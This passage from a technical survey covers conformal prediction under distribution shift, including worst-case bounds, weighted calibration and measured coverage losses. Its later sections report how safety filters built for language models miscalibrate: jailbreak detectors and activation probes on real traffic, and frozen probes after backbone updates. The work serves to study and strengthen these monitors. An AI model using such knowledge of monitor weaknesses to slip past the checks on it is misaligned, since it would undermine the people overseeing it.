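Suppose the hospital's share of hard cases has risen by two percentage points a month, and it has 100 confirmed diagnoses from each of the past 20 months. A case from m months ago is at a distance of at most 0.02m from a current one. With equal weights, the average distance is at most 0.21, so the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 42 points. If the weights halve with each month of age, the average distance is at most 0.04 and coverage falls by at most 8 points. However, these weights reduce the *effective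 sample size*, the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative, from 2,000 to 300. Setting all the weights to zero removes the coverage loss but makes the threshold infinite.

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) points out that fixed weights do not reduce coverage if the data are exchangeable, since every dᵢ is then zero. Weights based on likelihood ratios, as in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), instead depend on each case's features and correct for one particular shift, which the user has to know or estimate.

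Barber and colleagues also prove that mild departures from exchangeability cannot push coverage far above the target, as long as the effective sample size is large. Predicting which way coverage will move requires knowing more about the data. Coverage falls if outcomes are becoming noisier and rises if they are becoming less noisy. On data about electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a substantial period, while that of the weighted method stayed close to it.

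### Why selective risk is more fragile

A shift of 0.02 can add at most two percentage points to an error rate measured over all cases. It can add far more to the error rate among the cases a system answers.

Suppose a system answers 10% of questions and gets 5% of those wrong. Out of every 1,000 questions, it answers 95 correctly and 5 wrongly, and it leaves 900 unanswered. A shift of distance 0.02 can replace 20 of the 1,000. In the worst case, it replaces 20 questions that the system answers correctly with 20 that it answers wrongly. The system then gets 25 of its 100 answers wrong, so its selective risk rises from 5% to 25%. It still answers 10% of questions, so monitoring the answer rate would not reveal the change. If the system had answered every question with a 5% error rate, the same shift could have raised that rate only to 7%.

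The general formula follows from the quantity A(E − α) that served earlier to control selective risk on average (A marks an answer, E an error). Its lowest and highest possible values, −α and 1−α, differ by exactly 1, so a shift of d raises its expected value by at most d. If the expected value was at most zero in the calibration population, then

selective risk in deployment ≤ α + d/c,

where c is the share of deployment questions that the system answers. The user can observe c without any labels.

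To guarantee in advance that selective risk stays at or below a target α under every shift of size d, a system needs c(α − r) to be at least d, where r and c are its selective risk and answer rate in the calibration population. With α = 5% and d = 0.02, even a system that never makes a mistake would have to answer at least 40% of the calibration questions. A system that answers only 10% cannot be protected against these shifts, however accurate it is.

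The division by c is also why a limit on error over all cases does not guarantee the same limit within a subset of them. In *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) use conformal thresholds to decide when a language model in training has sampled enough attempts at a problem. Their theorem limits the share of all prompts on which the procedure stops at a wrong answer, but they note that it does not limit the share of stops that are wrong. If a procedure with a 5% limit stopped early on 10% of prompts, half of those stops could be wrong.

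The same division explains why an overall limit protects rare groups poorly. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that call tools such as an email program, where an attacker may try to alter the call's arguments. Arguments that specify an action's destination, such as a recipient or an account, made up about 12% of all arguments in the data. In one benchmark, a single threshold with a 10% limit kept the overall violation rate at 2.9% but let through every attacked argument of this kind.

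### Calibrating at a stricter level

If a shift of size d can add d to the error rate, the user can subtract d from the target error rate before calibrating. To keep errors below 10% under any shift of total variation distance 0.05, the user calibrates at α = 0.05. With 99 calibration cases, the threshold is the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th.

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) derives this rule as a special case and shows that no lower threshold is safe against every shift within the budget. At a distance of 0.10 or more, a shift can give one case in ten a score above any finite threshold, so no finite threshold is safe unless scores have a maximum, as one minus a probability does. In that case the only safe threshold is the maximum, and every prediction set contains every answer.

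Intervals widen quickly near this limit. If a model's prediction errors follow a bell curve, a 95% interval is 19% wider than a 90% one, and a 99% interval, which a budget of 0.09 requires, is 57% wider. A finite threshold at the 99% level also requires at least 99 calibration cases.

### Robust validation

A total variation budget allows the replacement cases to be anything, including cases unlike any seen before. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) instead limits the shift with an *f-divergence*. Let t be the likelihood ratio of a score, meaning how many times as common the score is in deployment as in calibration. An f-divergence is the average of f(t) over the calibration population, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and f(t) = (t−1)² gives a chi-square divergence. The user picks a budget ρ and looks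 for a threshold that keeps coverage at least 1−α for every distribution of scores whose divergence from the calibration scores is at most ρ. These distributions form a "ball" around the calibration distribution.

The ball contains infinitely many distributions, but the search for the worst one reduces to a problem with a single unknown. A threshold divides cases into those it covers and those it misses. The cheapest way to lower coverage is to multiply the frequency of all missed cases by one constant and that of all covered cases by another. For the chi-square divergence, a threshold with coverage β in the calibration population therefore has coverage of at least

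β − √(ρβ(1−β))

anywhere in the ball. The user solves for the β that makes this expression equal to 1−α, then takes the β quantile of the calibration scores. That quantile is the *worst-case quantile*, the highest value that the 1−α quantile takes in the ball. A small further correction allows for the limited number of calibration cases.

The table gives the required β for a target coverage of 90%.

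| Measure | Budget | Coverage to calibrate for |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.05 | 95% |
| Total variation | 0.09 | 99% |
| Total variation | 0.10 or more | No finite threshold |
| Chi-square | 0.01 | 92.6% |
| Chi-square | 0.1 | 96.1% |
| Chi-square | 1.78 | 99.5% |
| KL | 0.01 | 93.7% |
| KL | 0.65 | 99.994% |

The hospital's shift from 10% hard cases to 50% has a chi-square divergence of 1.78. With that as the budget, calibrating for 99.5% is enough, which takes about 200 calibration cases. The same shift is far too large for any finite threshold when measured by total variation. The results differ because adding a lot of weight to rare scores uses up a chi-square budget quickly.

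The 99.5% threshold would still be stricter than the hospital needs. At that threshold, 0.5% of the old cases are errors. Even if all of them are hard cases, the error rate among hard cases is 5%, and the new overall rate is at most 2.5%, against a target of 10%. The method guards against shifts that concentrate on exactly the missed cases, which a change in the mix of two broad groups cannot do.

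A score that never occurs in the calibration population has an infinite likelihood ratio, so no ball defined by an f-divergence of this kind, however large, includes a distribution that produces it. The guarantee therefore does not cover a new disease that gives scores no earlier patient had.

Choosing too small a budget does limited damage. If the user sets a chi-square budget of 0.01 and the true divergence is 0.1, coverage is at least 84%, compared with at least 80.5% without any correction.

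Cauchois and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. They trained on 70% of the original data, calibrated on the other 30%, and deployed on newer test sets whose makers had tried to repeat the original collection process. Ordinary thresholds gave 88% coverage instead of the intended 95% on new CIFAR-10 images (ten categories), and 80% instead of 90% on new ImageNet images (200 categories). The corrected thresholds consistently gave higher coverage, and Cauchois and colleagues describe the resulting prediction sets as not substantially larger.

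In another test, on nine regression datasets, they shifted the test data artificially along its main direction of variation and kept the chi-square budget at 0.01. On five datasets where ordinary intervals fell short of 95% coverage, the corrected intervals exceeded it on average. On one of the five, the shifted data had a divergence of 3.65, hundreds of times the budget, but coverage held because the worst case for a given divergence seldom occurs. On several datasets with large divergences, the corrected intervals still fell short of the target.

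### Budgeting only for what the user cannot see

A single budget for the whole shift treats a change in the inputs and a change in p(y|x) alike. Unlabelled deployment data are enough to estimate the change in inputs, so Ai and Ren correct for it directly by reweighting the calibration scores with estimated likelihood ratios. They set a budget only for the change in p(y|x). Their threshold is a weighted quantile of the scores at the stricter level from robust validation.

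Their simulation illustrates the benefit of a separate budget. The data had 50 features, the target coverage was 90%, and the KL divergence of the new p(y|x) from the old one was 0.01. The inputs also shifted, with a KL divergence of 0.64 in the strongest setting. These divergences add up, so a joint budget has to be 0.65, which requires calibrating for 99.994% coverage. That would take about 17,000 calibration cases, but the simulation had 1,000, and intervals based on the joint budget were often infinite. The separate budget requires calibrating for 93.7% coverage, and actual coverage was almost exactly 90% when the budget matched the true change.

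Ai and Ren then tested the methods on three datasets with a coverage target of 80%. The first came from a study of students' attitudes to learning, with outcomes partly generated by a model and two features removed to create a hidden difference between groups. In the second, a model trained on incomes in New York made predictions for South Dakota. The third used an experiment on sharing news about COVID-19 to predict the results of its replication. On all three, ordinary conformal prediction and reweighting alone fell short of 80%. A joint budget gave coverage well above the target. The separate budget came close to 80% over a wide range of values and gave much smaller sets than the joint budget.

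The benefit depends on estimating the likelihood ratios well, which is hard when there are many features. Any error in the estimates lowers the guaranteed coverage.

### Small changes to every score

Total variation also overstates the effect of shifts that move every score a little. Suppose scores have two decimal places and a new scanner adds 0.001 to each. No new score equals an old one, so the distance is 1, but coverage barely changes.

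The *Lévy–Prokhorov* budget that Aolaritei and colleagues use allows every score to move by up to ε and then a share d of cases to change arbitrarily. The worst-case threshold is the 1−α+d quantile of the calibration scores, plus ε. With 99 calibration cases, α = 0.10, d = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, the hospital takes the 95th smallest score and adds 0.03. If that score is 0.90, the threshold is 0.93, and the hospital lists every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.07. Conversely, the worst-case coverage of an existing threshold q is the share of calibration scores at or below q − ε, minus d.

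Setting ε to zero recovers the total variation rule, and an allowance of d ≥ α again leaves no finite threshold. Unlike an f-divergence, this budget covers scores that never occurred before. To translate a small input change, such as sensor noise, into a score change, the user needs a limit on how fast the score can change with the input. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, uses the same correction alongside one based on f-divergences.

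Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, object to total variation on related grounds. Coverage depends only on how much probability lies on each side of the threshold, but total variation counts differences anywhere in the score distribution, so rearranging scores below the threshold can produce a large distance without adding errors. They instead use the *Wasserstein distance* W, the average amount scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and show that coverage changes by at most √(2LW), where L is the highest density of the calibration scores.

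This bound is not always tight either. If calibration scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every score rises by 0.005, the bound allows coverage to change by 10 percentage points, but the true change is half a point. Xu and colleagues mainly use the bound as a quantity to minimise. They split W into a part due to the inputs, which they reduce by reweighting, and a part due to p(y|x), which they reduce by training the model on data from several sources. On six datasets, the remaining coverage gap was 3.2%, and the prediction sets were 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. Their method does not guarantee full coverage, and it requires retraining the model, so someone who can only choose a threshold cannot use it.

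### Where the budget comes from

All of these guarantees depend on a shift budget that the user isn't given. Cauchois and colleagues call the right level of robustness the most glaring open question in their work, and Barber and colleagues say their bound is meaningless if it is very large. There are several proposals for choosing the budget.

Cauchois and colleagues search the calibration data for regions of the input space that hold at least a chosen share of the cases, such as a third, and have unusually low coverage. They then raise the threshold until coverage reaches the target in those regions, and convert the increase into a budget. One version searches in thousands of random directions. A faster one fits a regression that predicts the score from the input, and searches only in the direction where scores rise most. The approach assumes that future data will vary roughly as much as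 present data do. This is reasonable if the hospital's future patients are a new mixture of its current ones, but the calibration data contain no information about a disease that has not yet appeared. Cauchois and colleagues describe the approach as heuristic. In its favour, all three versions they tried raised coverage by similar amounts on the new image test sets, although those shifts probably did not have the structure that the procedures assume.

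Ai and Ren suggest estimating an upper limit on the budget from a small labelled sample of deployment data. But the budget is only a means of limiting the error rate, and a user with such a sample can more simply measure that rate directly. With 99 labelled deployment cases, the hospital could calibrate on them and have an average guarantee without a budget. Both are easier than estimating a divergence in p(y|x) for every input.

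For weighted calibration, Barber and colleagues argue that qualitative knowledge of the shift is usually enough to choose the weights. Someone who knows that a population drifts gradually can give recent cases more weight without knowing how fast it drifts. That knowledge is a reason to expect the weighted threshold to do better than an unweighted one, but it is not enough to calculate the bound.

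Ai and Ren also suggest computing prediction sets for a range of budgets instead of trying to find the right one. The user can then see how much larger the sets become as the budget increases. The same calculation gives the largest shift under which an existing threshold still meets its error limit. If 3% of the calibration population scores above the threshold and the limit is 10%, the error stays within the limit for any shift of total variation distance up to 0.07. The user still has to judge whether a shift of 0.07 is plausible, but that question is more concrete than whether the data are exchangeable.

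Measured shifts suggest that 0.07 is not large. Coverage on the new CIFAR-10 images was seven points below target, so the score distribution must have shifted by at least about 0.07 in total variation. On the new ImageNet images, coverage was ten points below target, even though both test sets were meant to reproduce the originals. If a hospital with a 10% error target allowed for a total variation shift of 0.10, no finite threshold would guarantee that target.

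## How far error control has slipped in practice

The bounds in the previous section are for the worst case. Several groups have measured how much coverage is lost in practice when a threshold set on one dataset is used unchanged on another. The losses range from zero to more than 80 percentage points, sometimes within a single study, and the size of the shift explains little of that variation.

### Images: a good average over failing classes

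Much of the early evidence came from image classifiers. Cauchois and colleagues, for example, found 80% coverage on re-collected ImageNet photographs, against a target of 90%. By 2022 Fatih Yilmaz and Reinhard Heckel were looking for ways to reset thresholds using unlabelled images. In 2023 Kevin Kasa and Graham Taylor tested many vision models under several kinds of shift and, according to Lee's *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), found that substantial degradation was common.

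Average coverage can hide much larger losses in individual classes. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, set thresholds for 90% coverage on labelled data from one source, then measured each class's coverage on data from another. Three of their tests involve recognising human actions, with deployment data that came from new people, new camera angles, or a different dataset recorded with another sensor. The other three use CLIP, a general-purpose image model. In one, the deployment images were corrupted versions of the originals. In the other two, they calibrated on clip art or sketches and deployed on real images.

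The table gives coverage in percent, averaged over ten random seeds. The last column gives coverage for the weakest class when each class has its own threshold, again set from the old data.

| Change at deployment | Classes | All cases | Weakest class | Weakest class, own thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people (NTU-60) | 60 | 88.1 | 69.9 | 77.2 |
| New camera angles (NTU-60) | 60 | 92.4 | 80.3 | 87.5 |
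| Other dataset and sensor (N-UCLA) | 5 | 50.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Corrupted images (CIFAR-100) | 100 | 83.8 | 38.7 | 66.9 |
| Clip art to real images (Office-Home) | 65 | 98.1 | 19.2 | 86.4 |
| Sketches to real images (DomainNet) | 345 | 97.2 | 45.6 | 61.7 |

On Office-Home, average coverage was well above the target, but the prediction sets for one class missed the right label four times in five. If all 65 classes were equally common, that class would account for about 1.2 of the 1.9 percentage points of miscoverage. Someone watching only the average would conclude the threshold was too cautious and might shrink the sets further.

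Of the six shifts, only the change of dataset and sensor also ruined the average. Under that shift, the prediction sets held 0.72 labels on average, so at least 28% were empty.

Separate thresholds for each class keep their guarantee only if the examples of each class look the same as before, and in these tests their appearance changed. The results were mixed. On Office-Home the weakest class recovered almost fully, although the average set grew from 1.6 labels to 3.3. After the change of sensor, separate thresholds had no effect. On DomainNet the weakest class improved, but average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes fell from 86.9% to 78.0%, and the sets grew from 4.9 labels to 13.9. Han and colleagues point out that users cannot predict which of these outcomes will occur from any statistic computed from the old thresholds alone.

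These figures overstate the shift's effect on any one class. A single threshold doesn't guarantee coverage for individual classes even on exchangeable data, so some classes would have fallen short without any shift. The minimum over 345 classes will also pick out a class that happened to do badly on its test images. Neither effect explains a class with 19% coverage when the average is 98%, but a ten-point gap, such as the one for new camera angles, could have existed without the shift.

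### One pandemic, eight tasks

Lee's own study keeps the shift the same and varies the task. It uses one dataset of supply-chain records and eight classification tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms. The classifiers are gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Lee trained them on records from before February 2020 and calibrated them for 90% coverage on records from the first half of the period from February to July 2020. Lee then checked coverage on the second half and used records from after July 2020 as the deployment data. Lee repeated everything with 50 random seeds per task. The calibration sets held at least 35,737 records, so small samples do not explain the losses in coverage.

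The table gives mean coverage over the 50 models, in percent. Its last column shows the most important feature's share of the model's total feature importance.

| Predicted field | Classes | Coverage at the check | Coverage in deployment | Points lost | Top feature's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8 | 13.7 | 77.1 | 54.2 |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5 | 21.8 | 71.6 | 50.7 |
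| Sales group | 459 | 83.6 | 12.4 | 71.2 | 47.3 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2 | 72.7 | 18.5 | 48.8 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 95.0 | 83.7 | 11.3 | 28.9 |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0 | 81.4 | 10.6 | 23.9 |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 95.5 | 87.0 | 8.5 | 23.7 |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 42.6 |

A coverage loss of 77 points means the two score distributions were at least about 0.77 apart in total variation distance, a larger shift than anyone would have allowed for. Coverage for sales groups was already below 90% at the check. The more likely cause is drift within the half-year, since the calibration records came from earlier weeks than the records in the check. Lee attributes the shortfall to the 459 classes, but the coverage guarantee holds for any number of classes.

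The means hide wide variation among the 50 models for each task, which had the same records and settings and differed only in their random seed. On shipping points, the median model lost 1.2 points, but a minority with much larger losses raised the mean loss to 18.5. On sales groups, the median model had 0.5% coverage, and a few models with much higher coverage raised the mean to 12.4%.

To check whether the passage of time alone was responsible, Lee repeated the procedure on earlier data, training on 2018, calibrating on the first half of 2019 and deploying in the second half. No task lost more than 2.0 points. This suggests that the pandemic was the cause, but it is one event in one dataset, and the two sets of models were trained on different periods.

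Lee's explanation is based on the features the models used. In at least two of the three worst tasks, the model relied most on the sales document's identification number, and only about 2% of those numbers occur both in training and in deployment. A model that relies on a number it has never seen can give an arbitrary answer with high confidence. The 2019 test weakens this explanation, because document numbers are just as new in the second half of any year, yet coverage held in 2019. Either the models trained on 2018 data relied less on the numbers, or new numbers reduce coverage only when something else changes too.

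The accuracy results are also puzzling. On all three of the worst tasks, the model's first choice was right slightly more often in deployment than at the check, and on shipping conditions it was right 11.9 points more often. Prediction sets that always include the first choice cover the truth at least as often as that choice is right, so coverage of 22% is possible only if accuracy was at most 22% or the sets often left out the first choice.

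The score that Lee used can exclude a correct answer because the model is confident in it. The score adds up the probability of the true class and of every class the model considers more likely. A correct answer with a probability of 0.98 therefore scores 0.98, so a threshold below that excludes it and may leave the prediction set empty. Between calibration and deployment, the mean score on shipping conditions rose from 0.54 to 0.98 while the model became more confident. Lee describes the failing models as confidently wrong, but confidently correct answers would also raise the scores, so part of the collapse in coverage may come from the choice of score.

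A different score, which penalises long lists of classes, reduced the loss on some tasks. In a comparison over ten seeds, the loss fell from 73.5 points to 10.4 on sales groups and from 79.9 to 35.1 on payment terms. On shipping conditions it went from 60.4 points to 67.8, a difference too small to count as a change given how widely the models varied.

### Language models: another model's claims, another prompt

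A language model's answer often mixes true and false claims. One remedy is to split the answer into single claims, score each one, and delete those that look too unreliable. Calibration sets the threshold so that all the remaining claims are true with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a threshold still works when another model writes the claims.

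Chen and colleagues had small open models, including Qwen3-4B, write short biographies, solve competition mathematics problems and answer search engine users' questions. They set one threshold for deleting claims using 50 human-annotated examples written by GPT-4, and another using 50 questions answered by the model under test. With the GPT-4 threshold, the share of fully true answers could fall below the target, mostly when the target was strict, and the drop was largest on mathematics. Some scoring methods met the target with Qwen3-4B, but they deleted many more true claims and behaved differently with another model.

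Several things besides the change of writer could have affected these results. With 50 calibration examples and a 90% target, chance alone gives coverage a standard deviation of about four points. People judged the GPT-4 claims, while another language model, gpt-5-nano, judged the rest. Chen and colleagues did compare its labels with human ones. The measure is also lenient, because it counts an answer as fully true when the filter has deleted everything in it.

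A threshold can fail when only the wording of the prompt changes. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* tests this with Qwen3-4B on 1,172 school science questions, half of them used for calibration. The system withholds an answer when the model spreads its probability too widely over the four options. The limit on the error rate among answered questions was 10%, with a failure probability of 5%. The paper sets the threshold using a standard prompt with worked examples, then applies it to a prompt in formal academic language and to one that asks the model to reason step by step.

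| Prompt | Threshold from | Errors among answers | Questions answered | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard prompt | 7.3% | 86.9% | 63 |
| Formal | Standard prompt | 7.8% | 90.0% | 70 |
| Step by step | Standard prompt | 20.3% | 67.4% | 137 |
| Step by step | Step-by-step prompt | 6.7% | 36.0% | 24 |

Formal phrasing made almost no difference, while the step-by-step prompt raised the error rate to twice the permitted level. The paper attributes this to reasoning prompts making the model less certain, even about answers it gets right. That accounts for the drop in questions answered but not for the rise in errors. If uncertainty scores had risen for every answer, a fixed threshold would have withheld more answers and let fewer mistakes through. Wrong answers more than doubled, so the new prompt must have produced many mistakes with uncertainty scores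 below the threshold. The test covers one model, one benchmark and three prompts, so it shows that rewording a prompt can make a threshold fail but gives little evidence of how often that happens.

Moving a threshold between datasets can also make a system answer too few questions. The same paper calibrated thresholds on MMLU-Pro, which is much harder than the science questions, and used them on the science questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 28.8% of them, compared with 69.5% when its threshold came from science questions. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered none. A threshold moved between two sets of open-ended trivia questions also led to no answers. A system that answers nothing meets the error limit trivially, so a monitor that counts only errors would report no problem.

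### Safety filters on real traffic

Other filters also missed their targets, as the MTK jailbreak detector did with false positive rates of 11.6% to 27.2% against a target of 5%. Tehabsim and colleagues ran the same test on four other filters with four language models, setting each threshold on the curated Dolly instructions and applying it to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts.

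| Filter | What it examines | False positive rate on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The language model's internal activations | 12.4% to 19.8% |
| GradSafe | Gradients that the prompt produces in the model | 7.8% to 30.4% |
| Perplexity filter | How unusual the text is | 12.2% to 17.4% |
| HiddenDetect | The model's hidden states | 2.6% to 9.8% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could raise a rate to about 9%, so HiddenDetect's results are mostly within the range chance could explain, but those of the probe and the perplexity filter are not. On WildChat, the study's other collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of filter and language model exceeded 5%.

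Familiarity with Dolly can explain only part of the pattern. MTK has other Dolly prompts among its references, and the linear probe was trained on the same set, but the perplexity filter uses no reference prompts and its false positive rate still more than doubled. Curated instructions are probably also tidier than what people type into a chatbot.

False positive rates can exceed their target even without a distribution shift. Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 how likely each email was to be phishing. They tuned a threshold for 1% false positives on one part of their collection, and it gave 4.0% on another. The model used only 11 distinct scores across the whole collection, so changing the threshold could move the false positive rate only in jumps. A conformal threshold, which handles ties cautiously, gave 0.8%, but it caught 87.5% of the unwanted emails, compared with 93.8% for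 the tuned threshold. With a BERT classifier that produced 1,176 distinct scores, the tuned threshold gave 0.8%. An operator should therefore check how many distinct scores a filter produces before attributing a high false positive rate to a shift.

### A probe whose model changes underneath it

A probe needs little extra compute as a safety filter because it reads activations that the language model computes anyway, but it depends completely on that model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the language model with a related release, keeping the probes, thresholds and test prompts the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser had made a smaller change of the same general kind, varying only the precision and temperature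 of a fixed model.

Shire and Kim report 18 comparisons of false positive rates before and after an update, covering 16 updates of public models. The rate at least doubled in eight of the first group of nine. Most of these updates replaced a base model, which only continues text, with a version trained to follow instructions. The other nine comparisons cover later steps, such as a new version of an instruction-following model. The rate at least doubled in two of those and fell by more than half in one.

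The largest rise in the false positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came between the base model Mistral-7B and its instruction-trained version. The probe also caught more harmful prompts, 79.1% instead of 39.6%, so the update had much the same effect as lowering the threshold. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the instruction-following Mistral model, the false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its former level. An operator might easily mistake the drop in alarms for an improvement, even though the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%.

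AUROC, the usual quality check, does not detect this loss of error control. It measures ranking, as the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, and it changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but more harmless prompts exceed the threshold.

A small shift in scores can multiply the false positive rate. If scores for harmless inputs follow a bell curve, a 1% threshold sits 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Raising every score by half a standard deviation increases the false positive rate from 1% to 3.4%, and raising them by 1.3 standard deviations increases it to 15%. With a 5% threshold, the half-deviation rise gives 12.6%, which is 2.5 times the target instead of 3.4 times. The same shift therefore multiplies the false positive rate more when the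 target is stricter. Shire and Kim's measurements fit this. Of the ten comparisons in which the rate doubled at a 1% target, only five also showed a doubling at 5%. In 57 of 63 tests on their second group of updates, the change in the mean and spread of scores for harmless inputs predicted the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5.

Later training steps did little harm. Across four successive refinements of models that already followed instructions, the rate stayed between 0.78 and 1.06 times its old value. The difference between the two groups could come from starting with a base model, from the data, or from how Shire and Kim presented the prompts to the model, and they say their design cannot separate these causes. Operators would rarely swap a base model for an instruction-following one beneath a working filter, so these refinements are closer to ordinary practice.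 Shire and Kim used their own probes and public models with at most about nine billion parameters.

### What separates mild losses from severe ones

The size of a shift in the data is a poor guide to how much coverage is lost. Lee ran three standard shift detectors on the supply-chain tasks. All three detected a shift on all eight tasks, including the sales-office task, which lost no coverage, and the strength of the signal had almost no relation to the coverage lost (a rank correlation of at most 0.19). The loss on the same records could also differ greatly between models. On the shipping-conditions task, Lee's main models lost 71.6 points, while a different boosted-tree program called CatBoost lost 1.1. On the shipping-points task, CatBoost lost 61.8 points and the main models lost 18.5. The individual figures are rough because Lee ran CatBoost with only one seed and the main models varied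 a great deal between seeds.

A change in the base error rate, meaning how often the model is wrong before any threshold applies, predictably weakens error control. The paper on selective answering tested this by sorting its science questions into easy, medium and hard thirds according to the model's own uncertainty. It calibrated on an equal mix and deployed on a mix with half hard questions and a sixth easy ones. Qwen3-4B's error rate among its answers averaged 9.9%, compared with 7.0% without the shift. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 6.7% to 8.6%. These increases of two or three points are mild compared with the collapses in the supply-chain data.

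The same experiment looks much worse when measured by how often the error rate exceeded 10%. For Qwen3-4B, this happened in 47% of the shifted trials, or 31% when the sorting used another model's uncertainty, so that the hard questions were not simply those near the threshold. It also happened in 11% of the unshifted trials, although the guarantee allows 5%, so part of the excess comes from the design. The procedure tries 100 cut-offs without correcting for the number of tries. In the unshifted trials, the calibration and test questions are also two halves of one small pool, so the test half is harder whenever the calibration half is easier.

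To raise the base error rate, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The share of fully true answers fell sharply as the proportion grew. A requirement that every claim be true is especially sensitive to a higher base error rate. If a filter lets through one false claim in twenty, an answer with two false claims will still contain an error after filtering about 10% of the time, and one with five about 23%. Calibrating on answers with the same share of planted false claims brought the results back to the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty. Calibrating with 10% planted claims when deployment had 25% left the results far below the target.

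Lee proposes dependence on a single feature as a warning sign that can be checked without deployment data. Lee uses SHAP, which divides a model's predictions into contributions from each feature, and computes the largest feature's share. On the eight supply-chain tasks, the rank correlation between this share and the coverage lost was 0.83. Lee proposes treating a model as vulnerable when the share exceeds 40%. That rule flags all four tasks that lost more than 15 points of coverage and raises one false alarm, on sales offices.

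The evidence for the rule is thin. With only eight tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is 0.30 to 1.00. The 40% threshold comes from a gap between high and low shares in the same eight tasks. The number of classes predicted the losses almost as well in those tasks, with a correlation of 0.74. Lee then added eight datasets from other fields, and across all 16 the correlation was 0.85 and the number of classes no longer mattered. But four of the eight additions contain no real shift, so they show only that models keep their coverage when nothing changes. Two of the other four lost more than 15 points of coverage. The rule correctly predicted one, a forest-cover dataset with an 81.8-point loss, and missed the other, a network-intrusion dataset whose loss ranged from nothing to 73.5 points depending on the seed.

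Lee attributes the false alarm on sales offices to the stability of the main feature, the sales organisation, because 61% of its values occur in both training and deployment. But another table in the same paper shows no overlap for that feature between the two periods, so the explanation needs checking.

The rule also does not hold for every kind of model. For random forests, which average independently trained trees, the correlation was 0.30. A small neural network lost 78.4 points on sales groups and 60.6 on payment terms, although its top feature held only about 28% of the importance. A high share is a reason to check a boosted-tree model more closely, but a low share does not rule out large losses in a neural network.

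A new threshold can repair more when the scores still rank cases well. In Shire and Kim's updates, the ranking survived. In the first group, resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, and the probe could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well as before. With the step-by-step prompt, recalibration restored the error limit, but the system then answered 36.0% of the questions, down from 86.9% under the standard prompt. The worst supply-chain tasks look more like the step-by-step case. Thresholds that adapt during deployment recovered much of the lost coverage, but on sales groups they did so by listing between 74% and 89% of all 459 classes.

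## Reweighting the calibration data

A hospital whose share of hard cases has risen from 10% to 50% can still use its old calibration set, which contains the same kinds of cases in different proportions. Giving each hard case more weight and each easy case less makes the old scores reflect the new mix, so the hospital can set a new threshold without confirming any new diagnoses. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas, 2019) turns this idea into a guarantee for covariate shift.

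### Computing a weighted threshold

The weight of a case is its likelihood ratio w(x), which is the frequency of its input in deployment divided by the frequency of that input in calibration. At the hospital, an easy case has weight 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 and a hard one has weight 0.5/0.1 = 5. The hospital finds the threshold for a new patient with input x as follows.

1. Compute the score and the weight of each of the n calibration cases.
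2. Compute the new patient's weight w(x), and divide each of the n+1 weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Place each calibration case's normalised weight at its score. Place the new patient's normalised weight at infinity, because the score of the true diagnosis is unknown and could be higher than any other.
4. Take as the threshold the smallest score q for which the calibration cases at or below q hold at least 1−α of the total weight.

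Multiplying every weight by the same constant changes nothing, so the hospital could equally use weights of 1 and 9.

Suppose the calibration set has 900 easy cases and 100 hard ones, and that 9 easy cases and 19 hard ones score above a candidate threshold. These 28 cases are 2.8% of the set, but their weights add up to 9 × 0.556 + 19 × 5 = 100, which is 10% of the total weight of 1,000. The weighted threshold is therefore near the 97th percentile of the old scores instead of the 90th. Robust validation, a worst-case method, had to use the 99.5th percentile.

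The weight at infinity raises the threshold slightly further. For a hard patient, this weight is 5/1,005, or about 0.5% of the total. It matters more in small samples, because a hard patient's threshold is finite only if the calibration weights add up to at least 45, which takes about 45 cases, compared with nine when there is no shift.

### Why the weights restore coverage

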